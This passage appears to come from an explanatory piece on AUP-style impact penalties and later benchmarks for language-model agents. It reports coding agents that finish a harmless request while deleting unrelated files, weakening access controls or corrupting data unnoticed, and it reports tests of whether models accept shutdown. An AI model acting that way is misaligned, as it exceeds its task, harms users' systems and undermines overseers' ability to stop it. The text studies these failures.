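*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* describes an AUP-inspired penalty that restrains language-model agents during use, but the penalty is based on how other models score the agents' actions, not on what the agents could still achieve.

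Newer evaluations test for the same kind of failure as the early gridworlds. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) concerns coding agents that complete a harmless request but also delete unrelated files, weaken access controls or corrupt data. Users may not notice the damage because the task succeeded. In the Options gridworld, the plain agent likewise reached its goal but left the crate stuck in a corner.

*HarvestBench* (2026) measures how much language-model agents will give up to avoid killing animals. Every model it tested drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. So the weight the models gave a harm depended on the victim, whereas in AUP the designers set the weight, λ, themselves.

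Researchers have also tested whether language models accept shutdown. In the experiments Thorstad reviews, results varied widely between models and depended heavily on the instructions. The models' behaviour in these tests comes from their training and prompts, not from a penalty on changes in attainable utility, so the results are not evidence for or against AUP.
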